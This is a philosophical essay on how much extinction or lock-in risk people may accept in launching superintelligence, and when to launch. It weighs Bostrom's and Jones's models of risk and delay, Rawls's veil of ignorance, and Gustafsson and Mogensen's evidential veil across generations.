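Bostrom compares building superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", the condition being ordinary mortality. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. Some critics have preferred a comparison with Russian roulette, but someone who refuses to play Russian roulette walks away safe. A patient with advanced heart disease, by contrast, may have only months to live without surgery. A bypass operation could kill her, but if it works she gains many years. Whether and when she should have it depends on how she feels about risk, how much better her life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available.

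His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. People now alive can expect to live about 40 more years on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would give everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which works out at about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when:

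(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. More generally, launching increases the expected amount of life, adjusted for its quality, when:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%. If better medicine let people expect only 60 more years instead of 1,400, and life were no better, the limit would fall to 33%.

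Few people would accept a 97% risk of death for any prize. Bostrom points out that most would refuse even a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them. His later models therefore value each extra year less than the one before, at a rate he takes from health economics. In a choice between 40 years and 1,400, this change alone lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. A more serious limitation is that the simple model compares launching now with never launching and leaves out the option of launching later.

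### How long to wait

To allow for this, Bostrom supposes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Living people should then wait as long as another year of research lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than, roughly, their chance of dying in that year. If *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which it falls, the best wait is:

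*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, they should launch at once. The table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
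| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, people die during the wait and the risk falls only a little. If research is very fast, a wait of a year or two is enough.

Bostrom turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which overstates the harm of short waits. That rate would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people, but the real figure is about 62 million, or 170,000 a day. In the launch-or-wait example, research cuts the risk from 10% to 2% over 20 years, removing nearly 8% of the remaining risk each year. At Bostrom's death rate, living people should launch at once, but at the real rate they do slightly better to wait about a year and a half, after which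 about 6 million more of them can expect the long good life. At either rate, launching now is still better for them than waiting the full 20 years.

Bostrom also considers people who care less about the distant parts of their own lives. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, people who value all their years equally should launch now. If they discount later years at 3% a year, they should wait 29 years, because discounting reduces the value of the centuries they might gain but not the danger of dying soon. But if life after the launch would also be twice as good, they should launch now.

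Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in every area, because they can then study the real system. In one scenario, research reduces risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, and much less after that. If AGI already existed and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would last 1.3 years. If it were five years away and the risk today were 20%, living people would do best if developers hurried, paused briefly, and launched 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that his models don't support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could push development towards less scrupulous developers.

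### Wealth and years of life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones reaches much lower limits on risk when the main benefit of AI is wealth. He supposes that AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk is therefore as bad for them as losing about 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. Once it is worth ten times a year's consumption, they should stop using AI.

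When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make consumption 55 times as high but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, as economists often assume, they should stop after four and a half years or less, with a total risk of 2% to 4%. Jones (2025) later explained this by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. People who already live well need more years to enjoy what they have. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, however slowly extra consumption loses its value.

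In a second model, the risk comes all at once. With the faster-falling values, Jones finds that people should accept a risk of no more than 2% to 5% in exchange for 10% growth, and no more than about 3% to 7% even for infinite consumption. The limit rises to between 25% and 30% if AI also halves the death rate, because a longer life compensates directly for a risk of death. So the case for taking a large risk depends much more on whether superintelligence would keep people alive than on whether it would make them rich.

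Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts future generations. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as he gives them more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, since every later generation would live longer too. This result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. In the launch-or-wait example, later people get long lives whichever date the developers choose, so their longer lives are no reason to hurry. Jones recognises that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered.

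Jones also notes that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Bostrom's does the same. A launch that was sure to kill 800 million people chosen at random, and gave everyone else 1,400 years, would count as no better than one with a 10% chance of killing all eight billion. The two launches give each living person the same odds, but they are very different for later generations because the first is certain to leave survivors who could have descendants.

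### What the calculation leaves out

A reader of Bostrom's forum version objects that any earlier generation could have reasoned the same way. Suppose people in 1600 expected to live another 30 years, and an alchemist offered them an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing everyone. Taking it would have raised their remaining life expectancy to 70 years. Almost certainly nobody alive today would then have been born, and the calculation would not have counted this as a loss.

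Bostrom replied to a related criticism that he does not think the person-affecting stance is correct by itself. He said it might be one part of a more complicated view, or one party in a "moral parliament", where several moral theories each get a share of the votes. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it means that his tables cannot determine a launch date until the other theories are weighed too. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the disclaimers too convenient. He calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" and holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this part first.

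People who care only about those now alive still care about others besides themselves. Bostrom expects these concerns to roughly cancel out. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. The launch-or-wait example supports this view. Waiting raises a young adult's chance of the long good life by about six percentage points, after allowing for the chance that he dies in the meantime, but lowers his grandmother's by about 90. If she cared about each grandchild as much as herself, she would need at least 15 of them to prefer waiting.

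A wish for humanity to continue does not cancel out in this way. Häggström cares about people who have not been born, and Bostrom's model does not include that concern. Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes but says they belong in the analysis he set aside. Leaving them out matters even on a person-affecting view, because a living person's hopes for humanity after her death are among the things she stands to lose.

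Years of life are also a narrow measure of how well a life goes. Another reader pointed out that people want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that AI could explain the world to them, and that most people already don't understand how most technology works. His formula also assumes that life after the launch is worth living. He remarks that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence than his limits suggest, because some of them might survive it. But if the survivors spent centuries miserable in a locked-in world, their long lives would make the outcome worse.

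Häggström's main complaint is that developers have not asked the public. His earlier paper called for some form of democratic consent, and he now proposes that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch. He doubts they would get it. He expects that most ordinary people would think it mad to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to launch anyway on the ground that people misunderstand their own interests.

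Bostrom answers that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, and an analysis of the risks can help her make it. He is asking how each choice would affect people's interests, regardless of who ought to choose. That reply is fair as far as it goes, but the surgical analogy hides the difficulty, because one patient can refuse an operation without stopping another from having it, while a decision about superintelligence applies to everyone at once.

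### The oldest and the youngest

People now alive therefore have conflicting interests. In the launch-or-wait example, contractualists who compare the strongest single complaint on each side will favour the man of eighty over the woman of twenty, because he loses nearly everything if the developers wait, while waiting would improve her prospects by only a few percentage points.

A vote among people now alive might favor waiting, even though launching now gives the long good life to more people in total. A person gains from an immediate launch only if her chance of dying within 20 years is more than about 8%. That is true of most old people, but Bostrom puts the median age of the world's population at a little over 30, and most people of that age have a smaller risk. So most people now alive would probably have better prospects if the developers waited. The total is still higher with an immediate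 launch because the old, though fewer, each gain much more than each of the others loses.

Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, on which living past about seventy adds little to how well a person's life has gone. If this view were true, the best launch date would be significantly later. He suspects that it seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would cure. Even under present conditions, old people often want to go on living. One study asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their last year they would trade for excellent health, and over two-thirds would part with a month or less.

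This is a reply to the claim that more life would be worth little to him, but not to the claim that fairness requires putting the young first. If a launch fails, the woman dies at twenty, sixty years younger than he is. But fairness to the young does not clearly favour waiting. The 1.24 billion people who die during the wait include children with cancer and young mothers who die in childbirth. A dying child has lived even less than the woman of twenty, and has just as strong a complaint against waiting as the old man does.

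### Killing and failing to rescue

All of these comparisons treat killing as no worse than letting die. When only the strongest complaints count, killing would have to be about eleven times as bad as letting die to change the verdict.

If deaths add together, a much smaller moral difference between killing and letting die is enough to favor waiting. Launching now kills 800 million people on average. Waiting still carries a 2% risk, so it kills about 135 million on average. That is 665 million fewer people killed, but waiting also lets 1.24 billion more die. Anyone who thinks killing is at least twice as bad as letting die should therefore prefer to wait, even if they count only people alive today.

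The distinction between harming people and failing to help them perhaps matters less when the people at risk are also the ones who need help. Imagine 100 people on an island who all have a disease that will eventually kill them, and a ship that can take them to hospital. If the captain sails tonight, there is a 10% chance that a storm sinks the ship and kills everyone aboard. If she waits for the storm to pass, the risk falls to 2%, but 15 of the passengers will die on the island. Sailing tonight saves 90 people on average, and waiting saves about 83. If she sailed and the ship sank, it would be odd to say she had killed the healthy to save the sick. Many people would think she was entitled to sail, especially if the passengers had agreed.

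If half the people aboard were not ill and had never asked to go to hospital, the captain would need a much better excuse for taking them into the storm. A launch would endanger many people in that position, who want an ordinary life and do not wish to live for a thousand years. If Häggström is right about public opinion, they may be the majority. The surgical analogy works best for people who want the operation, and it does not justify developers in imposing the risk on everyone else.

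### How far a generation may favour itself

Future generations will exist only if humanity survives, but some present people may have selfish reasons to risk extinction. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents*, a short forum post, imagines a choice between activating AGI today, with a 50% risk of extinction, and waiting 70 years, when the risk will be 1%. A 55-year-old who thought only of himself might choose today, since he will not live another 70 years, but anyone who took all future generations into account would be appalled by that choice.

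In the launch-or-wait example, waiting deprives 580 million living people of the long good life on average and adds 8 billion later people. If those later lives count as a gain, the living would have to give their own lives about 14 times as much weight as later ones to justify launching now. The case for waiting doesn't depend on the very distant future. If only the next eight billion people counted, waiting would still add 640 million of them on average, slightly more than the number of living people who lose.

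Some partiality is plainly permissible. Nobody has to give up her life so that a stranger can be born, and parents may spend money on their own children that would do more good elsewhere. But permissions like these mostly let people keep what is theirs or spend it as they choose. A man who may refuse to donate a kidney to a stranger who needs one still may not take a stranger's kidney to save himself.

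How far this limits the living depends on what happens if the launch fails. If the result is extinction, many contractualists would say that the living have taken nothing from people who never exist, so the permission is wide. If the result is lock-in, people born afterwards will have lost the power to govern themselves so that earlier people could live longer, which is much closer to taking the kidney. The living could still plead that their lives were at stake, a far better excuse than the extra comfort in the nuclear waste case, but they would still have to risk as little harm to later people as they can.

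Present people and later generations both benefit from waiting for part of any delay in launching AI. In one of Bostrom's fuller models, if the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, even a self-interested generation should wait more than eight years. The living would then choose to launch at a risk of about 21%, while someone speaking for later generations would tell them to continue the research.

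Bostrom worries that if the people in charge are always neither very old nor very ill, each new group may find its own reasons to put off launching advanced AI. The old and the sick of every generation would then die as they do now, including the later people for whose sake the first generation waited. Later people gain nothing from delay alone, so a generation that waits on their behalf has to use the time to make the launch safer.

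## The veil of ignorance across generations

A generation that decides how much risk to take for its own benefit is judging its own case. John Rawls designed the original position, his imagined meeting behind a veil of ignorance, to remove this kind of bias. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls was generalising the social contract theories of Locke, Rousseau and Kant. He also meant the original position to cover duties to later generations, but he had to alter it for that purpose and later changed his mind about how.

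### One generation, without knowing which

In Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), the people choosing principles behind the veil of ignorance do not know their class, their talents, what they value in life or how they feel about risk. They also don't know how rich or advanced their society is, or which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. Each wants to do as well as possible for herself and takes no interest in how the others do. Since nobody can tell which principles would favour her, nobody can bargain, and the same arguments persuade everyone. Rawls thinks we can therefore work out what they would choose by following the reasoning of one person picked at random.

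Rawls lets the people behind the veil know that they are all alive at the same time. He rejects a meeting of everyone who will ever live, or who could ever live, because it would no longer be "a natural guide to intuition". He wants anyone to be able to take up this standpoint at any moment by reasoning as if she lacked the hidden information. Clayton Hubin, in *Justice and Future Generations*, found the restriction to people alive at the same time somewhat arbitrary. Finneron-Burns agrees, and doubts that people from different centuries are any harder to imagine than people who do not know their own age or sex.

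Rawls's further reason was that questions of justice arise among people who can cooperate to their mutual advantage, and people alive today can gain nothing from cooperating with people born in 2300. *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice* (Cormack, 2019) calls this the mutuality problem.

But if everyone at the meeting belongs to the same generation, they will reach the wrong conclusion about saving, meaning what a generation gives up so that later ones have more. A woman at the meeting does not know whether she lives in 1700 or 2300, but she knows that everyone present lives at the same time and that they cannot change what they inherited. "Previous generations have saved or they have not," Rawls writes. Either way, her generation will have more for itself if it saves nothing, so the people at the meeting would agree that nobody owes anything to posterity.

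The parties behind the veil could reason the same way about danger. They cannot undo the risks that earlier generations took, and they may gain by taking risks themselves, so they would have no reason to forbid a generation from risking the lives of later ones.

### Caring about the next generation

Rawls's original solution was to change what the people at the meeting care about. He supposed that each of them cares about someone in the next generation, and that everyone in the next generation has someone who cares about her. A grandfather then has a reason to protect his granddaughter even if he doesn't care about her directly, because he cares about his son and his son cares about her. This chain of concern continues through later generations into the distant future.

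Rawls thought that people with these concerns would agree on a principle of just savings. Each generation must save until just institutions are secure, and after that it need only maintain them. He wanted to avoid the much heavier demands of utilitarian models of saving. Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, mentions one by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which the present generation must save at least two thirds of what it produces.

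Applied to AI, the just savings principle would weigh heavily against lock-in, because it requires each generation to pass on just institutions, and people in a locked-in world could not repair unjust ones. It would not require anyone to hurry a launch to make later people richer.

Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that people care about their descendants. Brian Barry objected that Rawls's only reason for adding it was that he needed it to solve this problem. Rawls had admitted to this method in general, writing that "we want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution". Jane English pointed out that Rawls himself had argued against assuming that people at the meeting are benevolent. Rawls wanted the theory to rest on weak assumptions, and he thought benevolence would complicate it because he would have to specify how much people care and about whom. Finneron-Burns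 asks why people at the meeting should care about their descendants but not about one another.

It is also unclear how far their concern would reach. Arrhenius and Andersson, in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations*, note that the best way to help the next generation might be to use up resources that the one after it will need. Barry used the term "sleepers" for policies whose harm appears only after several generations. Deploying an AI system that served three generations well and then became impossible to remove would be one. The appeal to family lines can deal with sleepers only if each parent cares about everything their child will care about, including what happens to the child's own children.

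Even if the chain holds, Arrhenius and Andersson think it protects later people for the wrong reason. They imagine someone planting a bomb in a park, where it kills several children. People may disagree about whether this is wrong because of the lost well-being or because it violates the children's rights. Now suppose the bomb has a timer and kills several children generations later. They believe most people would give the same reasons as before.

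According to the Same Reasons View, the fundamental reasons that make an act right or wrong are the same whether it affects present or future people, other things being equal. A mother may still put her own daughter ahead of a stranger, because the family tie means other things are not equal.

Rawls's original account conflicts with the Same Reasons View. It protects children alive today because they are free and equal persons, but it protects children born generations later only because harm to them would distress someone linked by a chain of concern to a person in the original position. This is especially awkward for Rawls because he came to justify his whole procedure by appealing to beliefs that citizens already share, and the Same Reasons View seems to be one of them.

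An AI system that locks in bad institutions for people born in 2300 is much like the time-bomb. On the Same Reasons View, those people have whatever complaint a living person would have if someone took away her power to govern herself. Human extinction is a harder case, since it leaves no later victims. Rawls's assumption that someone cares about each member of the next generation does not help here either, because it is trivially true if nobody is born.

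### Wanting earlier generations to have followed the rule

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls dropped the assumption that the people at the meeting care about their descendants. They are again interested only in how well they do themselves, but they must choose a principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Jane English had already suggested that, because Rawls's ideal theory assumes everyone complies with the chosen principles, each person should assume that earlier generations complied too.

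This rules out the extremes. If earlier generations had saved nothing, the people at the meeting would have inherited nothing. If earlier generations had saved nearly everything, they would have inherited a fortune but would have to pass nearly all of it on. Finneron-Burns expects them to settle on a moderate rate.

Mogensen finds it hard to say what "want" means here. If it refers to the savings rate people would most like their ancestors to have chosen, only very high rates would qualify, because people are better off the more their ancestors saved. Another difficulty is that if earlier generations had saved more or less, different people would have met and had children. Someone who is glad to be alive might therefore want her ancestors to have done exactly what they did, but it would be absurd to conclude that whatever they did was just.

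Arrhenius and Andersson also report two objections from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One is that the first generation has no predecessors, so a rule that requires saving cannot give it an inheritance. The other concerns cases where earlier generations' choices determine how many later generations there will be.

Gardiner's objection about the number of generations matters a great deal for extinction risk. A bad rule about saving would hurt the people at the meeting, because they would inherit less. A rule that let each generation gamble with extinction would not hurt them in this way. If the rule allowed every generation to take a 10% risk of extinction for its own benefit, and ten earlier generations had done so, humanity would have had only about a 35% chance of surviving. But everyone at the meeting belongs to a generation that exists, so they know that their ancestors survived every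 gamble. They would inherit the benefits of those gambles without having suffered the losses, and could sincerely want earlier generations to have followed the rule. Rawls's requirement therefore doesn't stop a generation from risking extinction, even though it stops it from spending everything.

### Who could be at the meeting

If the people behind the veil of ignorance all belong to one generation, they might neglect later people. Finneron-Burns considers several ways to include later people in the group and concludes that none of them works.

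One proposal is to include everyone who will ever live in the meeting behind the veil of ignorance. But who will live depends partly on what the meeting decides, so later people cannot attend as people who are certain to exist. As the philosopher Cécile Fabre puts it, the participants could choose a principle that results in their own non-existence.

Parfit thought it unfair for people at the meeting to assume that they will exist. He compared it to choosing a principle that greatly disadvantages women while knowing that one will be a man. David Heyd replies that existence is the one fact about themselves that people at the meeting cannot help knowing, and concludes that they should not decide questions that affect who exists. Barry has some sympathy for the idea that people who are never born do not count, but he thinks philosophers should have to argue for it instead of assuming it when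 they decide who attends the meeting.

Jeffrey Reiman, in "Being Fair to Future People" (2007), defends a meeting restricted to people who do or will exist, arguing that only they have interests. He also uses the veil to answer the non-identity problem. A person behind the veil does not know which individual she is, so she has no reason to care which individuals are born as a result of a policy. She will want only that life goes well for whoever is born.

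Reiman's answer works well for people born into a locked-in world. The developers could not defend themselves by telling a woman there that she owes them her existence, because nobody behind the veil would have given that fact any weight. Kumar reached a similar result by describing people's circumstances instead of naming individuals. But Reiman's answer offers little protection against extinction. Everyone behind his veil knows that they exist at some time, so none of them can fear never being born because of extinction.

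Trustees might represent whoever comes to exist in the original position. Finneron-Burns objects that Rawls wanted people to choose principles they would have to live under themselves, and a trustee might accept risks for others that she would not take for herself. A trustee who would never do this would closely resemble an impartial spectator, and Rawls rejected the idea that justice is whatever such a spectator would approve of.

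The remaining proposal, which R. M. Hare favoured, is to include all possible people behind the veil and hide from them whether they will ever be born. This treats existence like any other advantage that the veil conceals, but the great majority of the people choosing the principles would never live under them. Parfit thought the exercise made no sense, because people can imagine a different history in which they were never born, but they cannot suppose that they never exist in the actual history of the world and then ask what it would be rational for them to choose.

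Even if the exercise makes sense, Tim Mulgan thinks it leads to one of two extremes. Very cautious choosers might prefer that nobody be born, since any large population will include a few people whose lives are not worth living. If no lives were that bad, the choosers might instead want as many people as possible, to improve their own chances of being born, even if all those lives were barely worth living. Finneron-Burns finds both results unacceptable, which is partly why she uses Scanlon's contractualism instead.

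### The evidential veil

Finneron-Burns's survey suggests that the original position cannot be applied to choices about who exists. In *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) think it can, and that the problem comes from an assumption about what the people in the original position believe they are doing.

They begin with a case in which the first generation has two options. It can save nothing and leave no descendants, or it can save and have descendants who will live much better than it does. Behind the veil, people could reason as follows:

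1. Our choice of principle determines whether a second generation exists.
2. It does not determine whether we exist, because we are already here.
3. So we are not the second generation, and must be the first.
4. The first generation does best for itself by saving nothing and leaving no descendants.

The veil was supposed to hide which generation the people at the meeting belong to, but they have worked it out from their options. One might reply that the meeting should exclude any option that reveals this. Gustafsson and Mogensen answer that the veil is there to hide facts that distinguish one person from another. If the people at the meeting choose to have no descendants, everyone who ever lives belongs to the first generation, so belonging to it distinguishes them from nobody.

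The living could reason this way about AI. People born later will exist only if the launch succeeds, so anyone who assumes she is deciding about the launch can infer that she is one of the eight billion people alive now. She would then choose what the living would choose for themselves.

The argument depends on what Gustafsson and Mogensen call the Causal View, on which people at the meeting believe that their agreement causes certain principles to govern their institutions. They replace it with the Evidential View, on which the agreement only gives people evidence about which principles do, so a person who finds herself agreeing to a rule learns that her society follows it.

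People who cared only about what their choices cause would not care what those choices are merely evidence of. Gustafsson and Mogensen therefore also assume that the people choosing follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the option a person would most like to learn she will choose. Its rival, causal decision theory, recommends the option she can expect to cause the best outcome.

Mogensen uses Newcomb's problem to explain the difference between causal and evidential decision theory. A woman can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. The opaque box already contains $1 million if a very reliable predictor predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and taking both gets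 them an extra $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theorists usually take only the opaque box, because doing so is excellent evidence that it contains $1 million.

Rawls's argument that his choosers would save nothing resembles the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Their ancestors have already saved or not, and the choosers are better off keeping everything either way. On the Evidential View, self-interested choosers do have a reason to agree to a rule of saving. Everyone is assumed to comply with the rule, so if they agree to it, earlier generations must have saved too. Rawls then doesn't need to assume that the choosers care about their descendants, or require them to choose a rule they would want earlier generations to have followed.

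The argument about the first generation also fails, since its opening step is now false. The meeting doesn't determine whether a second generation exists. If people there agree to save, they should think they might belong to the second generation, which would be good news because that generation lives so much better.

They also don't have to approve of whatever history led to their own births. They are already certain that they exist, so no choice they make could give them new evidence about it. Because their choice does not change who exists, no one can choose herself out of existence, so the meeting can include everyone who ever lives, past, present and future.

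### Launch or wait behind the veil

In the launch-or-wait example, what people choose behind the veil can depend on who is in the group. Suppose a woman behind the veil wants the best chance of a long good life and thinks she is equally likely to be anyone in the group. Rawls favoured a more cautious way of choosing in some circumstances, but this simpler one is enough to show how the group's membership affects the choice.

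| What she knows about herself | Launch now | Wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| She is one of the 8 billion people alive now | 90% | 82.8% |
| She is one of 108 billion possible people, and may never be born | 90% | 96.9% |
| She exists at some time, and outcomes with more people in them count for more | 99.2% | 98.7% |

If she knows she is alive now, she should prefer an immediate launch. Waiting makes the launch safer, but she has a 15.5% chance of dying before it happens.

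Once she might be any of the 108 billion people, she should prefer to wait. She is very probably one of the later people, who lose nothing during the wait but would never be born if the launch failed. This calculation counts never being born as missing out on a good life, and waiting makes a failed launch less likely.

This version assumes that the same 100 billion people could be born whichever date the developers choose. If each date would lead to a different 100 billion, there are 208 billion possible people. Her chance is then 46.7% with an immediate launch and 50.3% with a delay, so she should still wait.

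Launching now becomes the better choice again if she knows that she exists at some time. Her chance of a good life is then the expected number of people who get one, divided by the expected number who exist. That is 97.2 billion out of 98 billion (99.2 percent) if the launch happens now, and about 104.6 billion out of 106 billion (98.7 percent) if it waits. Everyone born after a successful launch has a good life, and nobody is born after a failed one, so only people now living can exist and miss out. On average, 800 million of them miss out if the launch happens now and about 1.4 billion if it waits. Waiting still raises the expected number of later lives by 8 billion, but she no longer counts the absence of those lives as a loss to anyone.

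The first change in the verdict comes from including people who might be born, and the second from excluding the possibility of never being born. Neither change depends on new facts about AI.

### Which average to use

Behind the evidential veil, a person knows that she exists at some time. Gustafsson and Mogensen reject the method of calculation that could make this seem to favour launching now. It is hard to say how likely she should think it is that she belongs to a generation that may never exist. In *Social Contract Theory and Future Generations* (2019), his report on the project that led to their paper, Gustafsson describes this as a question about a coin toss. If one result leads to many generations and the other to few, is a person more likely to belong to one of the many?

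Gustafsson and Mogensen compare three answers in a simple case. The first generation has a well-being of 5 if it does not save. If it saves, its well-being is 1, but there is a 50% chance that a second generation of the same size will exist and have a well-being of 13. The table gives the value of saving under each method, then the results of applying the same methods to launching or waiting.

| Method | Value of saving (not saving is worth 5) | Launch now | Wait 20 years |
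|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditional ex ante average:** work out each person's prospects on the assumption that she exists, then average them | 7 | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| **Veiled average:** divide expected total well-being by expected population | 5 | 99.2% | 98.7% |
| **Ex post average:** find the average within each outcome, then weight it by the outcome's probability | 4 | 90% | 96.9% |

They endorse the ex post average, which favours waiting. The result matches the one for 108 billion possible people, but for a different reason. This method does not count never being born as a loss. A failed launch is terrible because everyone who exists in that outcome misses the good life, so the average is zero. The 1.24 billion people who die during a successful wait lower the average only slightly, because 108 billion people exist in that outcome.

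The conditional method gives a life the same weight however unlikely it is to occur. Gustafsson and Mogensen point out that this leads to an extreme and peculiar longtermism. The enormous number of people who have some tiny chance of existing would dominate every decision, yet it would matter only whether good lives remained possible, not how probable they were.

The veiled average leads to odd beliefs. If a woman using it learned that the developers had launched at once, she would put the chance of extinction at 0.8% instead of 10%, because far more people exist if the launch succeeds. Nick Bostrom has mocked similar reasoning with the story of a presumptuous philosopher, who infers from his own existence that the universe contains a vast number of people and is so sure of it that he sees no need for physicists to check.

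Gustafsson and Mogensen's main objection is that both of these methods can go wrong over a series of choices. For the veiled average, they describe a generation that decides whether to take a step before a chance event with two equally likely results. Without the step, its well-being is 1 or 17. If it takes the step, the good result gives it 18, and the bad result forces it to choose again. It can then either have no descendants and get 2, or have descendants, in which case the two generations' well-being averages 3.

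At the second choice, the veiled average favours having descendants, since 3 is more than 2. Foreseeing this, the generation values taking the step at 8 and not taking it at 9, so it doesn't take it. But it could have taken the step and then had no descendants, which would have given it 2 or 18 instead of 1 or 17. The same people would have existed, and they would all have been better off whatever the chance outcome. The ex post average never leads to this kind of mistake.

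Counting people who have already died gives a further reason to doubt that the evidential veil favours launching now. Gustafsson and Mogensen include everyone who ever lives, but the calculations above leave out the dead. Suppose there are 100 billion of them and none had the long good life. On the veiled average, the woman's chance of having that life is then 49.1% if the developers launch now and 50.8% if they wait, so she should prefer to wait. A safer launch makes it more likely that she is one of the many people born afterwards instead of one of the dead. The ex post average still favours waiting, and only the conditional method favours launching now.

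### What the evidential veil costs

Under the ex post average, waiting is better than launching now if there would be more than about 7.2 billion later people. Larger numbers add little to its score, which could never exceed 98% even with trillions of later people, compared with 90% for launching now. This may appeal to someone who thinks longtermists give too much weight to enormous future populations.

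However, the method gives no value to humanity's continued existence. Parfit imagines people who live for a thousand years but can have no children. This last generation does far better than the people in an endless series of ordinary generations. If longer lives are better, the ex post average favours ending human history.

Gustafsson and Mogensen describe a case with a similar result. In one option, the first generation has a well-being of 6 and the second has 2, an average of 4. The other option is a gamble with an even chance that both generations get 1 or that the first gets 9 and has no successors. The average is then either 1 or 9, so the expected average is 5, and the method recommends the gamble. Yet each generation, if it exists, would have a lower expected well-being in the gamble. The first would expect 5 instead of 6, and the second would have 1 instead of 2.

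They reply that someone behind the veil has no reason to mind. If her society takes the gamble, she is more likely to belong to the first generation, which does much better than the second. This answer is consistent for a self-interested chooser. But it means she accepts an even chance that there will be no next generation, partly because the gamble makes her less likely to belong to it.

*Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears 2023), a draft that predates the final version of Gustafsson's paper with Mogensen, raises a more damaging problem. It shows that the method can go against the interests of everyone affected by a choice. The proof does not compare the prospects of people who might never exist, so a defender cannot dismiss it by saying that such comparisons make no sense.

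There are also older objections to using averages. Whether it is good to have a child could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since their lives affect the average that the child would raise or lower. It could also be better to add a few miserable people than a larger number whose lives are good but below average. Gustafsson and Mogensen answer that people behind the veil care only about how their own lives go, so these objections would not move them. They concede that the objections might still count against deriving justice from a choice behind a veil.

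Gustafsson and Mogensen's solution depends on evidential decision theory, which is also controversial. Someone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem will see little point in choosing a principle because the choice would be good news about the past. The choice is also good news only on the assumption that every generation follows the principle, which real generations do not. Rawls made the same assumption when he described an ideally just society, but it is less helpful to people who must decide about AI while their competitors ignore the principle.

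Most of these difficulties arise because the number of people varies between outcomes, so they matter much less if the bad outcome is lock-in. Suppose 100 billion people are born later whether the launch succeeds or fails, but nobody gets the long good life if it fails. Then all three averages give the same result, 90% for launching now and 96.9% for waiting. The people behind the veil can agree to wait without deciding whether never being born is a loss.

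## How to choose behind the veil

People who agree about who stands behind the veil may still disagree about when to launch, because they may use different rules for choosing. The calculations so far used a simple rule: someone behind the veil picks whatever gives her the best chance of a long good life. Rawls thought she should sometimes consider only the worst that could happen to her. The economist John Harsanyi, who had used a similar device before Rawls, thought she should weigh each outcome by how likely it is.

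### Maximin

To follow Rawls's rule, called maximin, she compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Rawls used it to defend the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. He did not recommend it for everyday decisions. In *A Theory of Justice* he thought it made sense under these conditions:

- The chooser has no reliable way to estimate probabilities.
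- She cares little about what she could gain beyond the minimum she can secure by following maximin.
- The other options have possible outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Maximin gives no guidance in the launch-or-wait example. If the developers launch now, the worst that can happen to the person behind the veil is that she dies today with everyone else. If they wait, the worst is that she is one of the 170,000 people who die today of ordinary causes. She dies today in both cases, and since maximin ignores probabilities, it makes no difference whether the risk of extinction is 10%, 2% or one in a million. Under maximin, she would also have no reason to prefer either option to never building the system.

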